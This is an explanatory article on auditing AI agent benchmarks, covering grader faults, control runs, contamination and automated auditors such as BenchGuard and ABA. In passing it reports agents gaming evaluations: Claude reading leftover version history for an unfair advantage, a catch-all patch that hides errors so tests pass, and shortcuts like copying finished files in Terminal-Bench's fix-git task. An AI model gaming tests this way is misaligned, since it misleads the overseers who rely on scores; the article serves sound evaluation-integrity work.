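# Auditing agent evaluations with automated quality checks and human transcript review

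## What an agent evaluation consists of and how its score can mislead

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system works through tasks with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a program or a person scores the results. The system, called an agent, is a language model that acts in several steps, together with the software that runs it. Developers collect tasks into an evaluation suite, which is called a benchmark if they publish it for others to use. AI companies report benchmark scores with each new model and rely on them in decisions about safety. But the scores can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. An audit is a systematic search for such faults in the suite.

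### One task from instruction to score

In an invented coding task, a small Python library adds up invoices. Its function `invoice_total` crashes when an invoice has no lines. The agent's instruction is to make the function return zero instead.

The task author packs the library, with the bug still in it, into a container, an isolated file system with its own copy of Python. This container is the environment the agent works in. (In other suites, the environment may include websites, databases or a simulated customer.) The author also writes a reference solution, here a short patch that adds a helper function called `_is_empty` and returns zero when the helper finds no lines. The author then builds the grader against that patch. The grader consists of six tests hidden from the agent, one for the empty invoice and five for things the library already did correctly.

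A language model only produces text, so a scaffold has to connect it to the container. The scaffold wraps the instruction in a prompt, offers the model a shell and a file editor, runs each command the model writes, and feeds the output back until the model submits or runs out of steps. The harness is the software that starts the container, launches the agent, saves the record, copies in the hidden tests and runs them. An attempt scores 1 if all six tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that scored 1. The transcript is the saved record of an attempt, from the instruction through every command and its output to the grade.

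Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and the scaffold an "agent harness". It also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An auditor needs that distinction because an agent can end a transcript by saying it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

### False passes and false fails

Before adding the invoice task, its author runs the hidden tests twice to confirm that they fail on the original code and pass with the reference solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who build collections of coding tasks usually run no other check on their tests. This check shows that a score of 1 is attainable, but not that every correct fix earns a 1 or that only correct fixes do.

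Suppose one agent wraps the whole function in a catch-all that returns zero on any error. Empty invoices now come to zero and all six tests pass. An invoice with a garbled price, which used to raise an error, now also comes to zero, and no test covers that case. This is a false pass, because the attempt scored as a success although the agent did not do the task properly. A second agent writes a clean one-line fix, but the author's test file imports `_is_empty`, which exists only in the reference solution. The import fails and the correct fix scores 0, which is a false fail.

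False fails also include attempts where the agent had no fair chance of passing, for example because the container lacked a package. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for distinguishing these from the agent's own mistakes. Everything the agent needs to pass must be discoverable from the instruction, the supplied files or standard knowledge of the field. If something is missing, the task is at fault, even when the agent's solution was wrong for other reasons too.

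(Much of the literature writes "false positive" and "false negative" for these two errors. The same words also describe the mistakes of the checks that auditors run, so "false pass" and "false fail" are safer.)

A pass rate alone exposes neither error, since what it counts is

observed passes = attempts properly done + false passes − false fails

Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 attempts pass. If there are 20 false passes and no false fails, the agent succeeded in 30 attempts. If there are 20 false fails and no false passes, it succeeded in 70. If there are 15 of each, it succeeded in 50, so the pass rate happens to be correct even though 30 verdicts are wrong. Running more attempts reduces the random noise in the pass rate but doesn't correct a test that gives the same wrong verdict every time.

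Zhang and colleagues measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two language models judged every assertion (a single check inside a hidden test) against the problem description, and a suspected fault counted only if running a patch reproduced it. In 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks, a test rejected a correct fix, and 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed were wrong. These rates may not apply to benchmarks, which are usually screened more closely than training data. They also depend on a language model's judgment of whether each alternative fix was reasonable.

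The same data show that a zero pass rate can hint at a broken task. In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, a small model never solved 77, and 57 of those had a test that rejects correct fixes. Among tasks the model sometimes solved, the share was 20%. Anthropic likewise treats a zero pass rate over many attempts by a frontier model as most often a sign of a broken task. A zero pass rate is therefore a good reason to inspect a task, but not proof that it is broken, because some tasks are just hard. Pass rates give no similar hint about false passes, which made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty.

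People tend to blame the model first when a grader is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects in one suite, 24 of them false fails. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model for the discrepancy. This habit can leave large scoring errors uncorrected. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found problems with the evaluation, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

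### Task validity and outcome validity

What would a sound evaluation look like? Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, state two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity holds if the grade is positive if and only if the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

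ability ⇔ task done ⇔ positive grade

Each link can fail in either direction. If the container's version history still holds the author's patch, an agent can copy it. The bug is then fixed and the grade is correct, but the agent hasn't shown that it can debug. If the container lacks a package that the library needs, even a capable agent will fail. Both are failures of task validity, while the catch-all patch that passes and the one-line fix that fails are failures of outcome validity.

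Zhu and colleagues turned the conditions into the 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Ten items concern task validity. Three of these cover tools, such as whether their versions are stated. Three cover the environment, which should be reset between runs, give the agent no access to the answers, and stay the same after release. The other four cover implementation, including whether the benchmark has a program that can solve each task automatically. Twenty items concern outcome validity and are grouped by grading method, so an auditor applies only the ones that fit. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that compares answers with a known string, had two to meet, while WebArena, which tests agents on websites and mixes several grading methods, had ten. The last thirteen items cover reporting, including whether the benchmark's report estimates the effect of any unavoidable flaw, gives confidence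 intervals, and includes the score of an agent that does nothing. These items matter most when a flaw can't be avoided.

Of the ten well-known benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

But a high score on the checklist doesn't show that a benchmark is sound. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, all ten points for task validity. They also gave it the point for verified test cases, while noting that its paper mentions no verification process. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI later looked at the benchmark's tasks that models often fail and found that most had tests that may reject valid solutions. The checklist is best used as a guide to what to inspect, with evidence recorded for each item.

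### Brittle graders, leaked answers, missing controls

Most of the faults that an audit turns up belong to one of three families.

A brittle grader rejects valid work over a detail that the task leaves open. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of web service calls, one task required the agent to create a record. The server answered a successful request with status code 201, the standard code for "created". The check accepted only 200, so the minimal correct solution failed.

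Contaminated and leaked tasks let an agent succeed without the ability being tested. Contamination happens in training, when the training data includes the tasks or their answers. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination, as its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Leaks happen during the run. In some internal evaluations, for example, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

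Missing controls are a fault of the audit trail. They occur when nobody runs the suite on a case with a known correct score. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, contains airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One run of a do-nothing agent would have exposed this flaw before release. Zhu and colleagues found no report of such a run for nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

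The τ-bench fault is also hard to classify. Zhu and colleagues use it as their main example of failed task validity, but the checklist items it violates are in the outcome part, and their own score sheet gives τ-bench full marks for task validity. An auditor gains more from recording the mechanism ("empty submission passes because the target state equals the starting state") than from arguing over the category.

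### Error rates of the checks themselves

An audit's checks also produce errors, which can be described with three numbers. For example, a suite might have 200 tasks, 40 of them faulty, and an automated check might flag 46.

| | Faulty tasks | Sound tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the check flags (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of sound items that it does not flag (144 of 160, or 90%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems (30 of 46, or 65%).

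Precision depends on how common faults are, so a figure from one suite does not transfer to another. If the same check is run on a cleaner suite with only 20 faulty tasks in 200, it flags 15 of those and 18 of the 180 sound ones, and its precision drops to 45%.

Precision is also the easiest of the three to measure, since a person only has to look at what the check flagged. Two of the researchers on the SWE-Gym audit read 45 flagged and 30 unflagged assertions without knowing the check's verdicts. Both agreed with the flag on 33 of the 45, a precision of about 73%. Among the 30 unflagged assertions, one researcher found a problem in three and the other in one. The researchers chose how many of each kind to read, so estimating sensitivity also requires weighting the two samples by the total numbers of flagged and unflagged assertions.

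Published sensitivity figures should be read with caution for a related reason. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an automated auditor on ScienceAgentBench, a suite of scientific programming tasks, against 12 defects that the benchmark's authors had confirmed. Those 12 were found through auditing, and the paper acknowledges that others may remain, so the share of known defects a tool finds probably overstates the share of all defects it would find.

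### The order of an audit

An audit runs through five kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out of sight.

| Step | What an auditor can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Tests that demand more than the instruction states; answers lying in the environment | Faults that appear only when something runs |
| Control runs | Whether the reference solution passes and an empty or wrong submission fails | Solutions that nobody thought to try |
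| Contamination tests | Signs that the model met the tasks in training, or could reach answers during a run | Most grader errors |
| Transcripts | What agents did, and why each attempt got its grade | Shortcuts that no agent has taken yet |
| Human judgment | Whether a disputed solution is valid | Attempts that never reach a reviewer |

The checks are ordered from least to most resource-intensive. Reading the files takes a few model calls per task and no execution. Control runs need working containers but only a handful of runs per task. Contamination tests need access to the model under evaluation and must be repeated for each new model. Transcripts require full agent runs, often several per task, and can be very long. Expert time is the most expensive. Starting with the files also avoids repeated work. A bad test wrongly fails every attempt that triggers it, so an auditor who starts with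 transcripts will keep encountering a problem that could have been handled once in the files.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) followed roughly this order. A language model first compared the instructions for each of 731 tasks with the task's tests and reference patch, without executing anything, and flagged 161 tasks. Four combinations of model and scaffold then attempted every task, and a model judge read the failures. This second stage was far more expensive and flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. About four fifths of the flagged tasks were therefore found before any agent ran. Flags are only suspicions, but the 39 tasks that the first stage did not flag are reason enough to examine agent runs as well as task files.

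Starting with transcripts can also miss shortcuts that agents didn't take. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined the AutoLab suite, in which 24 tasks were open to shortcuts. Several agents solved such tasks honestly, so their transcripts look clean, but a later agent could still take the shortcut. An auditor can find it by reading the grader and trying to exploit it.

Some questions need human review, but it is slow, so it comes last. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the contributors who wrote the tasks read the agents' runs and output files and explained each failure, and a second group of reviewers checked their explanations against the record. They found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures, and concluded that finding such cases takes both domain expertise and time. An audit should therefore give its experts the disputes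 that faster steps could not settle. When the experts find a new kind of fault, the auditor goes back to the files and checks every other task for it.

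## Auditing task files and graders with language models

Before any agent runs, a language model reads a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment files together and reports any contradictions between them, citing the conflicting lines. For the invoice task, it would report that the hidden tests import `_is_empty`, a name that appears nowhere the agent can look. A reviewer who reads one file at a time can easily miss this, because the instruction is clear on its own and the tests pass with the reference solution.

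Two tools that work this way have published error rates. BenchGuard puts a task's files into one prompt. Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) gives the model a shell so it can open the files itself.

### BenchGuard's six phases

For each task, BenchGuard sends a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script, and descriptions of the input data and the environment. A few ordinary programmed checks run alongside. As *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* explains, the prompt leads the model through six phases:

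1. **Task.** Work out what output, metric and computation the instruction requires.
2. **Reference solution.** Trace the program line by line. Does it use the right files, columns, method and output format?
3. **Grader.** Trace the grading script. Does it measure what the instruction requires, and does it accept every valid format?
4. **Instruction.** Look for missing information, contradictions and impossible demands. A column name that the agent can look up during the run doesn't count as missing, but an unstated threshold or statistical method does.
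5. **Environment.** Look for wrong paths, absent packages, and needs that the container can't meet, such as network access.
6. **Consolidation.** Merge duplicates, split compound findings and write the final list.

The last phase treats two findings as the same defect if one repair would resolve both, and as separate defects if one could be fixed while the other remained. Without such rules, a model may report one missing detail three times, as a fault of the instruction, the reference solution and the grader.

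Every finding gets one of four categories, which divide into 14 subcategories.

| Category | Defects it covers |
|---|---|
| Ground truth (the reference solution) | Wrong logic; wrong data; wrong output format |
| Evaluation (the grader) | Bias toward one solution; checking something the instruction doesn't request; rejecting valid formats; wrong tolerance; ignoring randomness |
| Instruction | Missing requirements; contradictions; impossible tasks |
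| Environment | Missing or conflicting packages; wrong paths; insufficient resources |

When a fault could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, the model must assign it to the instruction, so the counts by category partly reflect this rule.

Findings also carry a severity label. Critical means that the task is impossible or fundamentally broken, High means that valid solutions get the wrong grade, Medium means that some valid approaches are disadvantaged, and Low means that the problem is minor. The model also gives a confidence score, which is its estimate of the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard labels estimates of 0.8 and above "Confirmed", 0.55 to 0.79 "Likely" and 0.3 to 0.54 "Possible", and it drops anything lower. The label "Confirmed" is misleading because it reflects only the model's own confidence.

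### A grader that looks for drug names

One task in ScienceAgentBench, a suite of scientific programming tasks, requires a ranked list of drugs with "one SMILES per line". SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a string of characters. For example, the antiviral drug foscarnet can be written `C(=O)(O)P(=O)(O)O`. But the grading script tests `if "Foscarnet" in pred[i]`, which searches a line of the agent's output for the drug's name rather than its SMILES string.

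In phase 1, the model determines that each output line should hold a SMILES string. In phase 3, it reaches the search for "Foscarnet", which no SMILES string can satisfy. Phase 6 reports this mismatch as one finding in the evaluation category, with the instruction and the line of code as evidence. An agent that follows the instruction fails, even though it could pass by writing drug names instead. Under BenchGuard's definitions, the severity is at least High.

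The maintainers could make the grader compare SMILES strings or change the instruction to request names. Either repair changes what the task requires, so *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* recommends that a person approve such repairs.

### How many known faults BenchGuard finds

The best test of BenchGuard used BIXBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics questions. Domain experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, independently of the tool. The researchers divided these revisions into 24 issues and counted how many BenchGuard found from the files alone.

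| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches | Findings to read | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Five models pooled | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

A partial match points to the right area without identifying the exact problem. Pooling findings helps because the models miss different issues, but it leaves far more findings to read. Requiring agreement between models shortens the list but misses many issues, since only 11 of the 24 had an exact match from at least three models.

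The count of 20 depends somewhat on which language model judges the matches, since two other models given the same pairs of issues and findings produced counts of 19 and 17. The mix of issues is a bigger limitation. Twenty-one of the 24 were details missing from the instruction, and three were errors in the reference solution. None was a fault in the grader or the environment, so the result provides almost no evidence of how well BenchGuard finds such faults.

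ScienceAgentBench doesn't fill the gap. Its 12 confirmed defects include one grader fault, the SMILES case. From the files alone, Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12, and the five models together found 11. BenchGuard produced the list of defects, so these figures measure how consistently models find the same defects, not independent recall.

### An auditor that opens the files itself

ABA divides the work between two agents. The evidence collector downloads the benchmark's code and data, works out what counts as one task, and writes a script that produces a record in the same format for every task. Each record contains the instruction, the expected answer, and the locations of the tests, reference solution and environment files. It also notes where the grading code is and which images or documents the task depends on.

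The auditor agent then examines each task in a fresh session. It opens the files and returns findings. Each finding has a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, file paths to the evidence, an explanation of the harm and a suggested fix.

This arrangement can find faults that BenchGuard can't, because BenchGuard skips files that aren't text. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, shows a painting and asks what kind of building it was made for. The answer key lists "royal palace". ABA's auditor recognized the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, a fresco for a convent in Florence, and reported that the correct option was "religious institution". A human reviewer agreed.

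To set the severity, the auditor imagines giving only the instruction to five competent developers in the field. The severity is 0 if most could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. A task that is clear but very hard also gets a 0. The severity is 1 (minor) if they could get there with deliberate work, like consulting documentation, but some would reasonably choose an interpretation that the tests reject. It is 2 (major) if no amount of expertise would make up for what the instruction leaves out, or if the tests check the wrong thing.

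ABA's static mode uses only the task's files. Its trajectory mode also uses recorded agent runs and test output, which expose faults that appear only during execution. On the benchmarks audited in both modes, static mode flagged an average of 53% of trajectory mode's major issues as major.

### How common the faults are

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* reports a static audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share of benchmarks with a major issue may differ from 25.7%.

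| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Math | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

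The kind of fault also varies by domain. Math tasks usually have a single numeric answer and a simple grader, and 65% of their major issues were in the instruction. In safety and retrieval, where graders often rely on model judges and rubrics, more than half of the issues were in the evaluation.

A domain's average issue rate is a poor guide to any one benchmark. Among the safety benchmarks, ABA flagged major issues in 115 of 116 PrefCleanBench tasks but in only 6 of 200 SAGE-Eval tasks. PrefCleanBench's near-100% rate probably reflects one fault that every task shares, or a rubric that doesn't suit the benchmark, rather than 115 separate mistakes.

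The defect rate also depends on the severity threshold, so anyone quoting a rate should state what counted as a defect. ABA flagged 85 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (12%) as having major defects and another 142 as having minor ones, for a total of 31%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is broken is much closer to the total than to the rate for major defects alone, though the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

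### Checking ABA against people

The strongest test of ABA compared its findings with proposed fixes to Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark's maintainers, who weren't trying to test ABA, proposed fixes to 22 of the tasks. The ABA researchers set aside four tasks where the changes were housekeeping, such as more memory, and counted 21 separate issues in the other 18. ABA matched 14 of these issues exactly and three in part.

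One of the exact matches concerned a task to set up a virtual machine that accepts keyboard input from programs. The tests looked for a control socket at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, but the instruction didn't specify that path, so many valid setups would have failed.

This test used trajectory mode, so ABA would probably find fewer than 14 of the 21 from files alone. Of ABA's 24 findings, 14 matched the maintainers' fixes, a precision of 58%, but some of the other ten may be real faults that the maintainers hadn't addressed. The researchers also reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks outside the maintainers' fixes and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

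In a separate study, human raters reviewed static findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings (54 according to the paper's appendix) and at least partly agreed with 91%. For 30 minor findings, they fully agreed with 63% and at least partly agreed with 83%. Precision was higher in trajectory mode, where the raters fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings on SWE-bench Verified.

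None of the 12 benchmarks came from the medical or safety groups, so the two highest rates in the table above were not checked by humans. The overall 25.7% is the share of tasks flagged, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. The study doesn't show which of these effects is larger.

With Opus 4.6 in both tools, ABA exactly matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard exactly matched 13, while each found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. ABA costs more, averaging about $0.60 per task in static mode with the newer Opus 4.7, compared with $0.12 for BenchGuard on BIXBench with Opus 4.6. Running BenchGuard with five models cost about $0.29 per task and found 20 issues.

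BenchGuard's procedure is also available as a set of instructions for coding agents. Using these instructions, OpenAI's Codex alone matched 20 of the BIXBench issues. On ScienceAgentBench, Codex recovered only seven defects and Anthropic's Claude Code recovered ten. These samples are too small to show which tool is best, so it is safer to run two or more different models and pool their findings than to rely on finding a single best one.

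### Checking components and tools with COBA

In 2026, *AgentSuite* introduced COBA, a pipeline that combines rule-based checks with model-assisted review to find mismatches between the parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA's results closely match those of expert reviewers.

The division resembles BenchGuard's, but COBA's taxonomy also covers wrong results from tools. This matters for suites in which an agent books flights or updates records through an interface, because the agent can make the right call and receive a wrong reply. BenchGuard leaves interactive tool use to future work. Rules are also useful on their own. A short program can check that every tool in the expected actions exists, and give the same answer each time at almost no cost.

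### Several audits of Terminal-Bench 2

Several people have audited the same 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, which allows a rare comparison between audits. The benchmark's builders had already vetted the tasks unusually carefully, with an average of three hours of human review per task and an agent that tried to cheat on each one.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *every benchmark is broken*, describes an audit by one person, who gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and had it rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. Fifteen tasks received a 3 or lower. After reading them, the auditor agreed with ten of the ratings, considered two to be false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

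In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re combined automated checks with a model judge and found defects in 28 tasks. The most common defect was a mismatch between the instruction and the tests. They released the repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| *every benchmark is broken*, files only | 15 flagged, 10 upheld |
| ABA, static mode | 24 flagged, 5 of them as major |
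| Maintainers' proposed fixes | 22 changed, 18 for faults that could affect an agent |
| Buchanan and colleagues, checks and model judge | 28 defective |

The audits differ in which faults they find, not only in how many. In the task `fix-git`, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them. The agent could open a folder containing copies of the finished files, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so it could pass by copying them without merging anything. Opus 4.5 gave this task its lowest rating, but ABA missed the fault even though it had agent runs to read.

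In `extract-moves-from-video`, by contrast, Opus 4.5 wrongly flagged a 90% success threshold that the instruction plainly states. ABA found that the task depended on a live YouTube video, and the maintainers fixed this by putting the video into the container.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. A question about test coverage leads a model to look for tests that accept incorrect solutions, while ABA's question about five competent developers leads it to look for tests that reject correct ones, so an auditor should ask both.

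Some faults come from drift, which happens when something outside a task changes after the benchmark's release, such as a package that the task downloads. Of the 28 defects in the Terminal-Bench audit, 12 were drift, according to the fuller account in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). Auditors therefore have to repeat the check even if nobody has edited the tasks.

### Why task authors miss these faults

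Even three hours of review per task often misses a wrong file name or an unstated path, partly because of solution fixation, the tendency of designers to stay anchored to a solution they already have. An author who has written the reference solution reads the instruction with that solution in mind. Open choices then look obvious, so the author doesn't write them down. In a related effect that psychologists call the curse of knowledge, people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it.

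In one BIXBench task, the instruction asks for all genes with significantly different activity, but the reference program first removes two samples, KL3 and WL3. All five BenchGuard models flagged the unexplained removal, but the expert reviewers did not, perhaps because there was a sound scientific reason for it. An agent that keeps all the samples, as the instruction implies, may get a different answer.

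More expertise doesn't solve this problem, because the people who know the field best are also the most likely to fill a gap in the instruction without noticing it. A language model helps because it compares every line of the instruction with every line of the code, and reviewing many tasks doesn't make it less thorough.

### Why model findings need human judgment

Confidence scores can't separate real findings from false ones. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* cautions that BenchGuard's scores aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that about 90 of every 100 such findings are real. An auditor who accepts every finding marked "Confirmed" is relying on a score with no known error rate.

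False alarms can also be persuasive, because they come with file paths and a plausible explanation. One Toolathlon task requires sources for 20 AI models and gives official websites priority over code repositories. ABA reported that an agent following this rule could not pass, because the answer key for one model listed a personal copy of a repository. The human reviewer disagreed with the finding.

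Sometimes people agree on the facts but disagree about whether there is a defect. MedAgentBench tests agents on medical records. When an agent submits a change to a record, it is told that the request was "executed successfully", although no code performs the change. The maintainers chose and documented this design. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) objects to the message rather than the missing change, because the agent is never told about the design and the grader treats the message as evidence that the change happened. A language model can find the contradiction between the message and the code, but people have to decide what users should be able to expect from the benchmark.

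Experts can be wrong too. In one BIXBench revision, experts added a requirement to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. When a model and an expert disagree, a reviewer should check how the grader treats each answer before siding with either.

### Sorting the findings

The BenchGuard researchers sorted all 272 BIXBench findings that matched none of the experts' revisions, not even in part. They used five groups:

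| Group | Findings | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| General complaints about the grader, with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 | Dismiss unless someone can name a valid answer that fails |
| Objections to a defensible scientific choice | 48 | Ask an expert if the choice changes the answer |
| Requests to state what the environment already supplies | 44 | Dismiss after checking that the agent can see it |
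| Useful clarifications that don't affect the score | 44 | Save for the next edit of the task |
| Concrete contradictions that change the answer | 24 | Investigate first |

(The last column is advice and not part of the study.)

The 24 findings in the last group covered only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. One question asked about a jackdaw, but its answer key seemed to describe a zebra finch. In another task, the grader removed the minus sign from answers before comparing them. The researchers call these possible inconsistencies because the benchmark's authors hadn't confirmed them. The whole pass took less than an hour, since a reader can dismiss most findings quickly by opening the cited lines.

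An auditor can follow the same routine on another suite. The first step is to merge duplicate findings across models and tasks, because both tools examine each task separately and may report one fault in a shared grading script a hundred times. The auditor then reads the findings in order of severity, starting within each level with those that several models reported. Agreement between models only sets the reading order, because discarding findings that a single model reported would miss too many real faults.

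For each finding, a reviewer should open the cited lines and try to write a specific answer that would get the wrong grade. If nobody can construct one, the finding is at most a clarification. If someone can, submitting it to the grader settles most arguments about whether valid work fails. An expert still has to judge whether the answer is valid.

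## Running controls and testing the grader

A control run submits work whose correct score the auditor already knows. If the evaluation returns a different score, the fault lies in the evaluation rather than the agent. For the invoice task, the author's patch and the one-line fix should both score 1, and the catch-all that hides errors should score 0. The grader scores only the author's patch correctly. The other two submissions quickly show that it scores a valid fix too low and a patch that hides errors too high.

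Most controls need no agent run, and an auditor can repeat them whenever the tasks, the grader or the container changes.

### Seven control runs

| Control | Expected result | What a deviation means |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Passes every task | The container, the grader or the solution is broken, or something outside the task has changed |
| Valid alternative solutions | Pass | The grader is too strict |
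| An agent that does nothing | Scores 0 | The starting state already satisfies the grader |
| A guessing agent | Scores at the chance rate, near 0 for open-ended answers | Answers are easy to guess, or the grader accepts a list of every possibility |
| Deliberately wrong solutions | Fail | The tests are thin or the model judge is lenient |
| One submission graded repeatedly | Same verdict every time | The tests depend on timing or chance, or the judge is inconsistent |
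| Environment health check | Every attempt starts, ends and reaches the grader | The harness may be storing its own breakdowns as agent failures |

Auditors can't run even the first control on some suites. Four of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no program that could solve every task.

Valid alternative solutions take the most work to produce. They should come from a person or model that hasn't seen the reference solution, and an expert has to confirm that they are valid, because otherwise the grader may be right to reject them. Wrong solutions are easier to make. The auditor can delete a line from the reference solution, reverse a condition, or write a fix that handles only the example in the instruction.

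### What an agent earns by doing nothing

On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that outputs the whole database, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. A few tasks only require the reply to contain certain text, which the full database output includes.

This flaw is hard to fix because an agent that reads the policy and correctly refuses also leaves the database unchanged. A designer could require the agent to look up the booking, or check that its reply gives the right reason. If neither is practical, the do-nothing score should appear beside every agent's score as a baseline.

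The 38% figure applies to the original *τ-bench*, released in 2024. Its repository now directs users to a successor, τ²-bench, which has code fixes and new telecom tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports more than 75 task fixes across airline and retail in the release it used. But it describes the scorer as checking whether the final database exactly matches the target, so an agent that does nothing may still pass some tasks.

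The original also remains in use on Princeton University's public Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL runs a frozen copy of τ-bench, in which leaving the database untouched still passes tasks that require no change. HAL has separately published *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks and drops those with faults such as answer keys that are wrong or contradict the airline's policy. An auditor should therefore run the do-nothing control on the exact version under audit and not rely on the published 38%.

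A do-nothing baseline also helps interpret other scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), HAL's general-purpose agent scores 30% on the airline tasks with GPT-5, 20% with o3 and 10% with DeepSeek R1, all below the do-nothing baseline of 38%. Such scores can be accurate, since an agent can do worse than the baseline by making changes it shouldn't. But they are also a reason to check whether the harness graded every attempt, and in this case it had not.

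### Graders that reject valid work

A grader that compares exact strings will fail "1,200" when the answer key contains "1200". It may also require a format that the instruction never mentions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose grader requires the answer to start with "Answer:".

The grader's tolerances were too narrow in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after the scaffold was changed and the grading was repaired. HAL's page lists the model at 78% with the *Claude Code* scaffold. If that score predates the repairs, the new scaffold added about 36 percentage points and the repairs about 17. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also reports a 17% effect from the overly strict tolerances.

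The repairs involved scoring answers by hand. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an outside researcher brought the new results to the HAL team, which spent three days validating them. A simple earlier control could have been to rerun the reference code, round its output sensibly, and submit the result.

Beyond CORE-Bench, Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks from the evaluation organization METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

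Sometimes the instruction allows two answers but the grader accepts only one. BIRD tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries by comparing each query's output with a reference output. One question asks for details of "the country with the smallest population". If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only the first. Submitting both queries to the grader shows that it rejects one of them.

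A grader can also become too strict after release. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and its Chrome section checks live websites by looking for particular elements in the page's code. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes one task whose grader looked for an element labeled `search-date`, which the site had removed. The faults lowered one agent's score by 28 points. Rerunning a reference solution every month would have caught this, but OSWorld had no reference solutions.

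### Graders that accept wrong work

Lax graders usually test too few situations. In KernelBench, agents write programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares each program's output on random inputs with a reference output. The inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout, so a program that fails on other shapes can still pass.

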